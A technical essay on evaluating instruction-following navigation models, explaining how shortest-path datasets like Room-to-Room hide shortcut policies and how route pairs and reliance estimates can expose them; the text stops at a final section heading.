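# Testing whether a navigation model follows its instruction or just takes the shortest path

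## Why reaching the goal does not show that the instruction was used

A grounded language model ties language to a map, to images or to actions. Such models can be used to carry out route instructions. For example, a person writes "leave the bedroom, turn right, walk past the piano and stop in the library", and the model turns the words into a walk through the building. The model receives the instruction, a starting position, and either a map of the whole building or a camera view from its current position. It produces a sequence of moves that ends with a decision to stop. When the model works from camera images, researchers call the task vision-and-language navigation.

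Models learn the task from demonstrations, which pair an instruction with the route it describes. A model is usually counted as successful if it stops close enough to the goal. This is weak evidence that it used the instruction, mostly because of how researchers produce the demonstrations.

### How the routes come about

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard example, a dataset called Room-to-Room (R2R). It covers 90 scanned buildings. Each building has panoramic pictures from points about 2.25 metres apart, and a graph links the points a robot could move between. At each step, the model receives a picture from its current point and then turns the camera, moves to a neighbouring point or stops.

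To make each route in R2R, Anderson and colleagues picked a start and a goal, mostly in different rooms, and computed the shortest path between them. They kept only paths that were at least 5 metres long and had four to six edges, where an edge is one move between neighbouring points. This gave 7,189 paths with an average length of 10 metres. Crowd workers then wrote three instructions for each path, 21,567 in all. They were asked to write directions so that "a smart robot can find the goal location", and were told that the robot could take any path to the goal. The route an instruction describes is called its reference route, and in R2R it is always a shortest path.

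An episode counts as a success if the model stops less than 3 metres from the goal. The route is not scored because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, many instructions do not specify one. The model is also trained to head for the goal. At every step, the correct answer is the next move on the shortest path from its present position. Under "teacher forcing", the model makes the correct move during training whatever it predicted, so it never leaves the reference route. Under "student forcing", it moves by its own predictions and sometimes strays. The correct answer is then the next move on the shortest path from there, even if the instruction describes another way. One comparison agent in the same work is given the goal and walks the shortest path to it, and it succeeds 100% of the time without reading the instruction.

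*Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that an agent is not penalized for ignoring the language if it still reaches the goal. *Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gave the same warning and introduced a second dataset, RxR, in which 44.5% of the paths are not the shortest. R2R's paths mostly stayed close to the shortest ones in R2R-CE, a version for a simulator with continuous space, where the model takes small steps and turns instead of jumping between fixed points. *Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2021) compared the reference routes in R2R-CE with the shortest paths, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Only about 6% of episodes scored below 0.8.

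*SimpleVLN* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) still uses this recipe. New tasks come from sampled pairs of start and goal, with a language model instead of crowd workers describing a path between them. The model first imitates demonstrations and then practises on these tasks. It receives a reward of one if it stops within 3 metres of the goal and zero otherwise, so any route that gets there receives the full reward. *SimpleVLN* reports success rates of 76.7% on R2R-CE and 80.1% on the continuous version of RxR, higher than any system it compares against. On RxR, the practice stage also raised the similarity between the model's routes and the reference routes from 67.0 to 79.8 on a scale of 100. But a route that ends in the right place resembles the reference route more for that reason alone, so the rise does not show whether the reward teaches the model to follow the described route or to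 ignore it.

### One floor plan and four policies

A policy is a rule for choosing the next move. Suppose a building has the following plan, with 2 metres between neighbouring points. The bedroom is the start and the library is the goal.

```
dining room - gallery ----- gallery ----- gallery ----- library
    |                                                      |
west hall --- door -------- piano ------- clock ------- east hall
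              |
              bedroom
```

The shortest path runs through the hall and takes five moves over 10 metres, which is about average for R2R. A dataset built like R2R would contain this route with an instruction such as "leave the bedroom, turn right, walk past the piano and the clock, turn left at the end and stop in the library". It would never contain the route through the gallery, which takes seven moves.

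At least four policies produce the hall route when given that instruction. A step follower carries out each part in order. A destination planner picks out the word "library" and takes the shortest path there. A habit walker ignores the instruction. It leaves the room, takes the longer open stretch, keeps going for five moves because training routes are usually about that long, and stops. A first-turn reader picks out "turn right", then follows the path wherever it leads for the same five moves. All four walk the reference route exactly and end in the library.

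Now change the instruction to "leave the bedroom, turn left, go through the dining room and along the gallery, and stop in the library".

| Policy | What it uses | Hall instruction | Gallery instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step follower | Every step | Hall, reaches library | Gallery, reaches library |
| Destination planner | "Library" | Hall, reaches library | Hall, reaches library |
| Habit walker | Nothing | Hall, reaches library | Hall, reaches library |
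| First-turn reader | The first turn | Hall, reaches library | Gallery, stops 4 metres short |

Under the 3-metre rule, the destination planner and the habit walker succeed on both instructions, even though they fail to follow the gallery instruction from the first turn on. The hall is their default route, the one a model takes out of training habit whatever the instruction describes. The gallery is an alternative route, which leads to the same goal by a different path and, as is usually the case, is longer. The first-turn reader follows the gallery instruction until it stops, because the plan has no other fork where it could go wrong.

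### With a map and without one

*Translating Navigation Instructions in Natural Language to a High-Level Plan* (Zang, Pokle and colleagues, 2018) gives its model a graph of the whole building, in which nodes are places such as offices and corridors, and edges are behaviours such as "follow the corridor". Every route in the dataset is a shortest path. The model uses the graph, the start and the instruction to produce a complete plan before any movement begins. With these inputs, a model can in principle identify the goal from the instruction, compute the shortest path on the graph and ignore the rest of the text.

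Zang and colleagues' results illustrate how little the ordinary scores show about whether a model used its instruction. In buildings familiar from training, the best model's plan reached the right goal in 61.36% of cases and matched the reference route exactly in 61.17%. In new buildings the figures were 41.81% and 41.71%. So when the plan reached the goal, it nearly always followed the described route. But the two figures would be just as close for a model that used only the destination and planned its own route there, because that route is the same as the reference route. Measures of path fidelity, which compare the route taken with the reference route, cannot distinguish the two policies when both produce the same route. Zang and colleagues recognized this problem and tried a few instructions for longer routes between the same two places.

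Even with a map, the destination planner works only if it can identify the goal without the route. Many of the instructions in that dataset end with something like "enter the next room on your left", and nobody can find that room on a map without working through the earlier steps. The planner can skip the route description when the destination has a name or a distinctive landmark, but mostly can't when only that description identifies the destination.

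In an unseen building, a model with only a camera cannot compute the shortest path, but it can still search for whatever looks like the final landmark. Jain and colleagues found signs of this behavior in an agent trained with a reward for reaching the goal. On a set of longer, indirect routes, its path fidelity was 20.4 out of 100 both with the full instruction and with only the last five tokens (words or pieces of words). A second agent, rewarded for path fidelity, scored 34.6 with the full instruction and 25.3 with only the last five tokens, so the removed text contained information that an agent could use.

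In *Structure over Reasoning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a much stronger searcher. Their untrained navigator uses a small vision-language model to rate each direction by how much it looks like the goal phrase, from which a filter removes any route words. A separate component reads the route description and proposes where to go next. On detailed route instructions in unseen scenes, the full system succeeded in 42.1% of episodes and the version without the route component in 36.6%. Two runs of the same system can differ by up to 7 points, so the gap may be noise. With a smaller budget of moves, the gap was 0.7 points, which puts the goal-phrase version near 35.5%. The best rival system, in which the same small model chose every move using the full instruction, succeeded in 27.1%. The goal-phrase version still used the whole instruction to decide when to stop, but it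 outperformed the rivals while steering only by the goal.

Following movement habits alone is a less successful strategy, though in 2018 it came close to matching the weak trained models of the time. Anderson and colleagues included an agent that turns to a random heading and makes five forward moves. It succeeded in 13.2% of test episodes, against 20.4% for their trained model and 86.4% for people. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) found strong regularities in the training moves: a left turn hardly ever follows a right turn, and the number of forward moves clusters around an average. They then trained an agent that received only its own previous action and a list of the moves currently possible. Under teacher forcing, it succeeded in 17.1% of episodes in unseen buildings, compared with 16.3% for the random-heading agent and 19.6% for the full model. Under student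 forcing, its success rate fell to 3.2%.

A habit such as moving forward more plausibly explains part of a model's behavior than all of it. *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* (2023) reports that when the instruction gave no direction, an agent named HAMT stopped about 65% of the time and otherwise moved roughly forward. Given a phrase like "turn left and go forward", the agent responded strongly but kept some of its bias towards moving forward. A single model can therefore use both the instruction and a habit, and how much it relies on each may vary from one junction to the next.

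If a model uses only a few words of its instruction, they are probably turn words, since it can act on these without recognising anything. In *Are You Looking?*, Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) observed that "turn right" may depend only on the geometry of the route, whereas "stop at the door" refers to an object the model has to recognise. When they removed the visual features from two leading models of the time, the models did better in R2R buildings they had not been trained on. This shows that success on R2R required less matching of words to the scene than the task description suggests, though not that those models ignored the other words.

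### Shortcut learning and the idea of the test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the problem its general name and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In navigation, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the usual data without using the information the task is meant to test. A destination planner's shortcut produces the shortest path, but a rule of always going forward would also be a shortcut, wherever it led, because the term does not refer to distance.

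Their toy example has the same structure as the floor plan. A small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network scores very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes move to other positions, because it had learned location and ignored shape. It could not have learned from the training pictures which of the two the experimenters cared about, and testing it on more pictures from the same source, however many, would not have exposed the mistake.

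Test data can come from the same distribution as the training data or differ from it systematically, in which case they are called "out-of-distribution". Geirhos and colleagues argue that only out-of-distribution data can reveal a shortcut. R2R's unseen buildings are only partly out-of-distribution. Their rooms and furniture are new, so the split tests whether a model can recognise things in unfamiliar places. However, the routes come from the same procedure as the training routes, so their shapes do not differ systematically from those seen in training.

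Geirhos and colleagues also adapt Morgan's Canon, a maxim from animal psychology, to say that one should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its performance. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model follows instructions, but it is not evidence that the model takes a shortcut. A step follower trained on R2R would score just as well as a destination planner, so one cannot tell from the benchmark result which of the two a model is.

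To tell the policies apart, one can test the model in cases where they lead to different behavior. Researchers in image recognition do this with pictures that contain conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. The closest equivalent in navigation is a route pair, two instructions with the same start and goal but different routes, such as one through the hall and one through the gallery. A looser version uses a counterfactual instruction, which is feasible in the scene but differs from what the model has been trained to do there, and may have a different goal. One can then measure how often the model follows the instruction (the follow rate) and how often it does what it usually does instead (the default rate). The two rates need not add up to 100%, since the model may do neither. Another test, instruction removal, deletes the instruction, cuts it short or replaces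 it with an unrelated one, and measures how well the model still performs.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, a good out-of-distribution test needs a well-defined intended solution, which an instruction to turn left into a wall lacks. In *NavBind*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing four recent navigation models at 3,252 forks where both branches were open. At each fork, they kept the position and the history of the walk fixed and changed only the part of the instruction not yet carried out. The two versions required different moves within the next four actions, so a model that gave the same actions for both was wrong on at least one. The model with the highest published success rate of the four on RxR, 56.1%, gave the same actions at 85.8% of the forks. Another, with a success rate of 54.4%, did so at 32.4%.

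## The 2018 experiment with two routes to the same kitchen

In their longer-route test, Zang and colleagues gave the model two descriptions of the way from the same office to the same kitchen, one following the shortest path and the other a detour. The model planned the described route both times. How strongly this shows that the model follows instructions depends on what it was given, especially its last stage, which rules out every move that the map does not allow.

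### The map as a list of triplets

Sepulveda, Niebles and Soto (2018), in *A Deep Learning Based Behavioral Approach to Indoor Autonomous Navigation*, proposed the kind of map that the experiment uses, the behavioral graph. Its edges are behaviors, which the robot performs from its camera images without tracking its exact position. An edge and the places at its two ends form a triplet. In an example that Sepulveda and colleagues give, a trip from office 1 to office 8 takes five triplets:

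1. office 1; leave and turn right; corridor 1
2. corridor 1; follow the corridor; hall 1
3. hall 1; cross the hall and turn left; corridor 2
4. corridor 2; follow the corridor; entrance of office 8
5. entrance of office 8; enter on the right; office 8

Each corridor is two places in the graph, one for each direction of travel. A robot that has turned right out of office 1 is in "corridor 1, rightward", which has different edges from "corridor 1, leftward".

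Zang and colleagues use 11 behaviors. The robot can leave a place to the left or right, or go straight into the place opposite. It can turn left or right at an intersection, go straight at a T-junction, follow a corridor, cross a hall and turn left or right, and enter a place on its left or right. No behavior turns the robot around, which matters for the kitchen test. An edge can also list landmarks that the robot may pass, such as paintings or tables.

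They assume that the robot can carry out any valid plan, so the model only has to translate the text into a sequence of behaviors, for example "leave to the right, follow the corridor, turn left, follow the corridor, enter on the left". This sequence and the starting place are enough to recover the whole route from the graph.

### From words to a plan

The model receives the graph as a list of triplets. It has to get the destination from the text, because the destination is not a separate input.

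The first stage turns words and triplets into vectors. Each word gets a ready-made vector of 100 numbers, and each triplet gets a vector that marks its two places and its behavior. One recurrent network then processes the words and another processes the triplets, each going item by item and keeping a memory of earlier items. Each network runs in both directions, so the resulting vector for "right" also reflects the words before and after it.

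Next, an attention layer compares every triplet with every word. If G_i is the vector of triplet i and I_j the vector of word j, the layer computes

```
e_ij = G_i · W · I_j                   affinity of triplet i and word j
a_ij = exp(e_ij) / sum_k exp(e_ik)     weights, which add up to 1 for each triplet
R_i  = sum_j a_ij · I_j                the instruction as weighted for triplet i
```

where training sets the numbers in the matrix W. The triplet for leaving the office to the right might, for instance, put most of its weight on the words "exit" and "right". The model then joins R_i to G_i and compresses the result. This gives it one vector for every edge on the map, which combines the edge with the words that fit it best.

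A third recurrent network, the decoder, outputs the plan one behavior at a time. At each step it takes in the previous behavior, computes a second set of attention weights, this time over the triplets, and scores each behavior and a "stop" symbol.

The mask adds zero to the score of "stop" and of every behavior that is possible from the robot's current place in the plan, and minus infinity to all other scores. Suppose the robot is in the office, and the decoder gives "follow the corridor" 2.0, "leave and turn right" 1.6 and "leave and turn left" 0.9. The robot can't follow a corridor from inside an office, so the mask rules that out and the model picks "leave and turn right".

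The mask contains no information about distance or the destination, and no other part of the model searches for short routes. If the model tends to take the shortest path, it must have learned to do so in training.

### What the model learned from, and how it scored

The training data could certainly have taught such a preference, since every route in it is a shortest path. Crowd workers described routes in 100 simulated buildings with 6 to 65 rooms each. The training set has 8,066 pairs of an instruction and a plan, from 88 of the buildings. One test set has 1,012 pairs with new routes in those same buildings, and the other has 962 pairs from the remaining 12. (These add up to 10,040, although Zang and colleagues put the total at about 11,050.)

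Of the 6,064 distinct plans in the training set, 2,002 have two instructions each. Unlike in a route pair, the wording differs but the route stays the same. A model can learn from these examples that two instructions may describe the same plan. But the training set has no instructions that describe different plans for the same start and goal, unless two shortest paths happen to tie.

The main score is exact match, the percentage of plans identical to the reference plan. Zang and colleagues also scored versions of the model with parts removed and an older two-step method. That method first generates a plan without using the map, then searches the map for a route that fits the plan.

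| Model | Exact match, known buildings | Exact match, new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | 25.30 | 25.44 |
| Instruction only | 36.36 | 24.82 |
| Instruction only, with mask | 45.95 | 36.45 |
| Instruction and map, without mask | 57.21 | 33.36 |
| Full model | 61.17 | 41.71 |

The full model's goal match, the percentage of plans that end in the right place, was barely higher than its exact match. In known buildings, the difference was two plans out of 1,012. A destination planner would produce the same agreement on shortest-path routes, but the agreement can also arise without any planning. The instruction-only model had no map on which to plan a route, yet it scored 36.36% on both measures in known buildings. The agreement is therefore not evidence for either strategy.

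The near misses don't show whether the model follows its instruction or plans a route to the destination, either. *Translating Natural Language Instructions for Behavioral Robot Navigation* (Cerda-Mardini, Araujo and Soto, 2020) reports that 83.30% of the full model's plans in known buildings and 69.82% in new ones were at most one behavior away from the reference plan. A model that follows each step and slips once makes this kind of error, but so does a destination planner that picks the room across the corridor and enters on the left instead of the right. A destination planner's wrong plans should nearly always be the shortest way to wherever they end, so it would help to know how often the model's wrong plans were. None of the scores that Zang and colleagues report measures this.

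The versions with parts removed are more informative. In new buildings, where the correct plan has about seven behaviors on average, the instruction-only model got a quarter of the plans exactly right. It could not have computed a shortest path, so the wording alone must often be enough to reconstruct the route. Adding the mask raised its score to 36.45%. Also giving it the map as input, with the triplets around the start listed first, added only 5 points. A shortest-path planner needs the map to find its route, so this small gain suggests that the full model mostly wasn't planning shortest paths in new buildings.

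In known buildings the same step added 15 points, so shortcuts could account for more of the score there. With about 69 training plans per building, the model may have learned which moves usually lead to which rooms. But these comparisons are indirect, because the full model could rely on the map for plans that the instruction-only model worked out from the wording, and the two would still have similar scores. Zang and colleagues removed the map but never the instruction, so they did not measure how well the full model does with the map and only part of the text.

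### The attention maps

Zang and colleagues also plotted the decoder's attention weights for one correct plan on a graph of 72 triplets, with one column for each step of the plan and one row for each triplet. At each step, the high weights clustered on triplets from a particular neighborhood of the building. The researchers took this as a sign that the decoder attends to the relevant part of the map, but mentioned other cases that were harder to interpret.

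The plot is weak evidence about whether the model follows its instruction, because it shows weights on the map, not on the words. A destination planner would also need to look up the connections near the robot at each step, so its plot could look the same. Some of the clustering may come from how the model receives the map. The triplets are mostly in alphabetical order, so those that start from the same place are next to each other, and the recurrent network blends each one with its neighbors.

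High attention weights also may not identify what a model uses. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks that classify texts and answer questions, and that compute attention with the same formula as the decoder here. The weights correlated only weakly with how much the output depended on each word. In one negative film review, the model put a high weight on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found different weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the prediction practically unchanged.

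Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a second set of weights with the same output shows only that the first is not the only possible explanation. They also objected that the substitute weights did not come from a trained model. They advised checking, for each task, whether attention improves performance. When they made all weights equal, the score of a news topic classifier barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960, while that of a classifier that detected diabetes from hospital records fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The comparisons by Zang and colleagues do not include this test. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the question as contested and notes that the early studies mostly concerned classifiers. It is therefore uncertain how far they apply to a model that writes plans.

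Both sides would accept an intervention as better evidence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which match people's intuitions, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone changes part of the model. A plausible explanation can be far from faithful. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), models trained on strings of brackets had an attention pattern that correlated with following a rule about nesting, but blocking the pattern could make the models apply the rule more often. The plot for the navigation model is plausible, but nobody intervened on the model to test whether the plot is faithful.

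### The two routes to the kitchen

The route test does intervene on the instruction. Zang and colleagues collected "a few additional natural language instructions" for longer routes, and they print one pair of instructions for comparison. The blue route, the shortest, leaves the office to the left, turns right at the corner, goes down the hall, turns right at the next corner and enters the kitchen in front of a table. The red route leaves the same office to the right, turns left at the end of the corridor and left again at the end of the next one, then passes a bookshelf and a table before entering the kitchen on the right. The model predicted the correct sequence of behaviors for both.

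The map and the start were the same, and the model always picks the behavior with the highest score, so the difference between the two plans must come from the wording. This rules out a habit walker, which ignores the text and would have produced the same plan twice. At least for this pair, it also rules out a destination planner, which would have taken the blue route both times. A kitchen makes the test fairly demanding, because in a building with one kitchen that single word identifies the goal.

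Zang and colleagues concluded that the model uses its instructions and "is not just approximating shortest paths in the behavioral graph". The first conclusion was never much in doubt, because the destination appears only in the text, so even a destination planner has to use some of the instruction. The second is correct for the red route, but it doesn't establish how much of the description the model needed.

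The model may have needed very little of the instruction. The red plan consists of turns, corridors and a door, and the instruction states each turn outright. A model could have translated the turn words in order and skipped the bookshelf and the table, just as the instruction-only model produced many correct plans with no map to connect landmarks to. Such a model would still be following the route instead of taking the shortest path, but the correct plan is no evidence that the model can find a place by its landmarks.

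A policy that takes shortcuts could also pass. Suppose a model uses only "turn right" and "kitchen" from the instruction, and after the first turn takes the shortest way to the kitchen that is still open. The turns in the two instructions (left, right, right and right, left, left) seem to describe two ways around the same block. If so, a robot that leaves the office to the right can't turn back, because none of its behaviors turns it around, and the shortest way still open may be the rest of the red route. Where a corridor ends in a plain corner, the mask allows only one turn anyway. The same thing happens in the building with the hall and the gallery, where no route to the library is shorter than the one through the gallery once someone has turned left into the west hall.

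Much of this depends on the mask, which raised the full model's exact match from 33.36% to 41.71% in new buildings and from 57.21% to 61.17% in known ones. In the additional matches, the decoder's own first choices would have led to a wrong plan, and the mask corrected it using the building's layout. A harder pair would have two routes that begin with the same turn and separate later, or a detour with a second junction where the shorter branch is wrong. A model that uses only the first turn and the destination would fail on either.

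The other weakness is that "a few" instructions and one printed pair are too little evidence to calculate a success rate. Zang and colleagues refer to an appendix for further examples, but their article doesn't report how many longer routes they tried or what share the model got right. Even on ordinary routes, the full model's plan was wrong in 39% of cases in known buildings and 58% in new ones, so some failures on longer routes would be normal. Readers need to know how much more often the model failed on longer routes than on shortest paths, and in particular how often it took the shortest path instead. A model that took the shortest path on half of the longer routes could still have produced the kitchen result.

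The result also comes from one trained network, and a later attempt to rebuild that network performed differently. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' implementation of the same design reached an exact match of 43.41% in new buildings, slightly above the original, but only 44.43% in known ones, where the original reached 61.17%. Their own variant, which uses several attention mechanisms in parallel, reached 51.40% in new buildings and 55.96% in known ones. Since two networks of the same design differed by 17 points in known buildings, they may also differ in how they handle a detour. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested their networks only on the original test sets, which contain no detours.

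## What a pass or a failure on an alternative route can prove

The kitchen result is a single success on an alternative route, from a network that got many ordinary routes wrong. To judge how strong the evidence from such a success is, or from a pass rate of 60%, it helps to list the ways each result could come about.

The simplest account has two unknowns, L and c. L is the share of episodes in which the model uses the instruction to choose its route. In the rest, it takes its default route. The model's competence, c, is the probability that it walks the described route correctly when it uses the instruction. An item counts as a pass only if the model walks the described route, so reaching the goal another way is a failure.

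On an ordinary item, the described route is also the default route. The model therefore passes both when it follows the instruction correctly and when it ignores it. On an alternative route, it passes only in the first case. The expected pass rates are

```
shortest routes:      S = L·c + (1 - L)
alternative routes:   A = L·c
```

### Why ordinary items cannot measure L

The first equation is the same as S = 1 - L(1 - c), so a model fails an ordinary item only if it uses the instruction and makes a mistake. A score of 90% means that L(1 - c) is 0.10, which is true of very different models:

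| L | c | Shortest routes | Alternative routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 0.86 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 90% | 40% |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 90% | 0% |

More ordinary items would give a more precise estimate of S, but they couldn't show which row is right, because S is the same in every row. In statistical terms, such data do not identify L. Even a perfect score is consistent with both a model that always follows the instruction and one that never reads it.

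The equation also implies that a model which sometimes misreads can raise its ordinary score by reading the instruction less. With c at 0.86, the score on shortest routes rises from 86% to 100% as L falls from 1 to 0. Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) report a pattern in *AlphaNav* that would fit this. They swapped "left" and "right" in the first clause of 389 instructions and counted how often the model's first turn changed direction. It changed in 44% of cases for a baseline model and 21% for a version trained with extra starts that faced away from the route, yet the latter had the higher success rate on ordinary episodes (43.0% against 39.4%). They trained one network of each kind, so the difference may be partly chance.

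Alternative routes provide the missing equation. Subtracting A from S gives 1 - L, so L = 1 - (S - A) and c = A/L.

Psychologists use similar algebra to separate deliberate memory from habit. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, describes a 1989 experiment by Larry Jacoby and colleagues in which people read 40 names and learned that none was famous. Later they judged whether names were famous. If they remembered that a name was on the list, they had a reason to reject it, but a vague feeling of familiarity was a reason to accept it. People who had read with full attention accepted the old names less often than new ones, while people who had monitored a stream of digits as they read accepted the old names more often than new ones. Jacoby's later "process dissociation procedure" compares a condition where the two influences conflict with one where they agree. *Asking the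 right questions* explains that this gives two equations with two unknowns. Balota notes that the procedure needs strong assumptions, such as independence of the two processes, and that these have caused controversy. The navigation version needs similar assumptions.

### Counting three outcomes

The pass rate on alternative routes doesn't separate two kinds of failure, so it is better to count three outcomes: the model followed the described route, took the default route, or did something else. Suppose that out of 100 alternative routes, a model follows 60, takes the default on 30 and makes other errors on 10. If a model that tries to follow the instruction and fails never ends up on the default route, the 30 defaults are the episodes in which the model was not trying to follow the instruction. L is then about 0.70, and c is 60/70, or about 0.86. The same model should pass about 90% of the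 time (60 + 30) on shortest routes, which a separate test can check.

L depends heavily on the assumption that failed attempts to follow the instruction never end on the default route. If a fraction q of them do, the 10 other errors are only a fraction 1 - q of the failed attempts, and L = 0.60 + 0.10/(1 - q). If q is one half, L is 0.80. If q is three quarters, L is 1, and the model has no default habit. The assumption is doubtful at a fork with two branches, where a model that misreads "left" enters the same corridor as one that ignores it.

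The other assumption is that c is the same on both kinds of item. A model that always uses its instruction, but is right on 90% of shortest routes and 60% of alternative ones, has the same two scores as the model in the example. The formula would give it an L of 0.70, when the true value is 1. The three-outcome count can often reveal this, because such a model's failures should include many wrong turns and early stops unrelated to the default route. But if the model happens to take the default route in three quarters of its failures, its results will match every number in the example. Telling the two models apart then requires further controls.

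L could also depend on the instruction. If a model falls back on its default when an instruction is hard to read, the estimate of c describes only the easier instructions, and a different set would give a different L.

In *What Should a Navigator Remember?*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted three outcomes, though only for the first turn and not the whole route. They took 82 episodes from R2R-CE in which the opposite first turn was also possible, and reversed the one word in each instruction that gave the direction of that turn. They recorded whether each system set off in the direction given, in the opposite direction, or roughly straight ahead.

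| System | Word | As told | Opposite | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwareVLN | Original | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| AwareVLN | Reversed | 43.9% | 54.9% | 1.2% |
| CA-Nav | Original | 64.6% | 26.8% | 8.5% |
| CA-Nav | Reversed | 26.8% | 67.1% | 6.1% |
| Peng and colleagues' system | Original | 82.9% | 13.4% | 3.7% |
| Peng and colleagues' system | Reversed | 70.7% | 22.0% | 7.3% |

CA-Nav turned as told in 26.8% of the reversed episodes, but it also turned in the reversed direction in 26.8% of episodes with the original word, so the word apparently made no difference. If we treat the original direction as CA-Nav's default, the formula still gives an L of 0.33. This is wrong because the formula assumes one fixed default for each item, whereas CA-Nav's other tendencies led it one way in some episodes and the other way in others.

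To correct for this, one can run the model on both instructions of a pair and measure how much more often it takes the alternative route under the alternative instruction than under the ordinary one. The difference is zero for CA-Nav, 37 percentage points for AwareVLN and 57 for Peng and colleagues' own system. However, AwareVLN succeeds far more often than their system on ordinary R2R-CE episodes, at 64.7% against 26.3%.

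### When reliance varies from fork to fork

A model may follow the instruction at some forks and its habit at others within the same episode. Suppose an alternative route has four forks where the described branch differs from the habitual one, and the model follows the instruction at each with probability 0.9. If it makes no other errors, it completes the route with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. It also passes every shortest route, because habit and instruction agree at every fork on those routes.

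The three-outcome count would misdescribe this model. The model leaves the described route at the first fork in 10% of episodes, which count as defaults. In another 24% it leaves at a later fork, so it follows the detour for part of the route and habit for the rest, and a scorer would probably file these episodes under other errors. The formula then gives an L of 0.90 and a c of 0.73, which wrongly attributes the later departures to poor competence instead of habit. The mistake would show up in the ordinary score, which the formula predicts to be 76% but is actually 100%.

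A more direct check is to record the fork where the model leaves the route and to compare routes with different numbers of forks. The model in the example would pass 90% of routes with one fork and 43% of routes with eight. If it decided once per episode, extra forks would lower its pass rate only by giving it more chances to make ordinary mistakes.

Reliance on the instruction seems to vary within real models. Sun and colleagues found that StreamVLN gave the same actions for both instructions at 26.7% of left-or-right forks and 37.2% of forward-or-left forks. The share of unchanged actions also rose with the length of the part of the instruction that described the route already walked, from 30.8% when that part had at most 47 tokens to 35.6% when it had at least 77. A detour with a long description has more late forks, so its average L could be lower than a short route's, even for the same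 model.

### How many routes a test needs

If a model passes all of n alternative routes, its true pass rate could still be well below 100%. A common estimate of how low it could be is the one-sided 95% lower bound, the pass rate at which n passes in a row would happen only 5% of the time. This bound equals 0.05^(1/n).

| Result | Lower bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
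| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Since Lc cannot be larger than L, these figures are also lower bounds on L if the mixture model holds. A single pass can refute the claim that a model always takes the shortest path, and a single failure refutes the claim that it always follows its instruction, but one result is weak evidence of how often the model does either. The bounds also assume that the researcher reports every route tried, so they don't apply if someone picks a success to print from a larger set.

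The uncertainty in mixed results is easy to underestimate. Thirty defaults in 100 routes give a 95% interval of about 21% to 40% for the default rate, so L in the worked example could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.79. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) reports similar intervals for a robot that states a plan before it reaches for an object. A counterfactual instruction changed the side named in the plan in 30 of 51 cases but redirected only 10 of 35 reaches (interval 16% to 45%). A correct plan is therefore weaker evidence of instruction following than a correct movement, and the kitchen test scored only plans.

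Routes in the same building aren't independent either. A model that can follow one route through a gallery can probably follow the next. Karim and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole buildings when they compute intervals. Their final model succeeded in 53.3% of 1,839 episodes in 11 buildings, with an interval from 47.1% to 58.8%. If the episodes had been independent, the interval would have been about 51% to 56%. By this comparison, the 1,839 episodes carry about as much information as 280 independent ones. For the same reason, 59 passes in a handful of buildings would not establish a pass rate of 95%.

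### What a pass leaves open

A model can have a high pass rate on many detours while ignoring most of the instruction text. On the kitchen pair, for example, it may have needed only the first turn and the destination. A third route that starts like the alternative and separates from it later would test for this. Suppose the building with the hall and the gallery had a second passage from the dining room to the library. The instructions for the gallery and for the passage would both begin with "turn left", so a model that used only that turn and the destination would walk the same way for both.

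A model might also use the rule that longer text means a longer route. Detours usually take more words to describe (46 against 33 in the kitchen pair), and long texts tend to go with long walks in ordinary training data. A model with this rule could choose the gallery without using any of the directions. Researchers can test for it with an equal-length route pair, two routes with the same number of moves and descriptions of about the same length. Neither path length nor text length then separates the two routes. A model that relies on length may still choose the same route every time, which passes one instruction and fails the other, so the pair should count as a pass only if the model gets both right.

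Editing a single word controls the length of the text even more tightly, but good edits are hard to find. Peng and colleagues' filter left 94 candidates out of 1,839 episodes. They checked only that the robot could go about two metres in the new direction, not that a full route to the goal existed. After the edit, the rest of the instruction may describe things the robot will never pass. Reversing a word can therefore show whether the model obeys a turn, but testing whether it follows the rest of the instruction requires a route pair.

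Some shortcuts are harder to anticipate. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-arm models on new combinations of object positions and instructions. One model, GR00T-N1.6, scored 100% on position instructions and 5% on colour instructions. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the model moved down at the word "red" even when the red object was at the top. Testing only position instructions would have missed this problem. A navigation model could similarly learn that "gallery" goes with a left turn, and would then pass the gallery instruction without looking for a gallery. Catching this would require an instruction that reaches a gallery by turning right.

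### Why a failure is ambiguous

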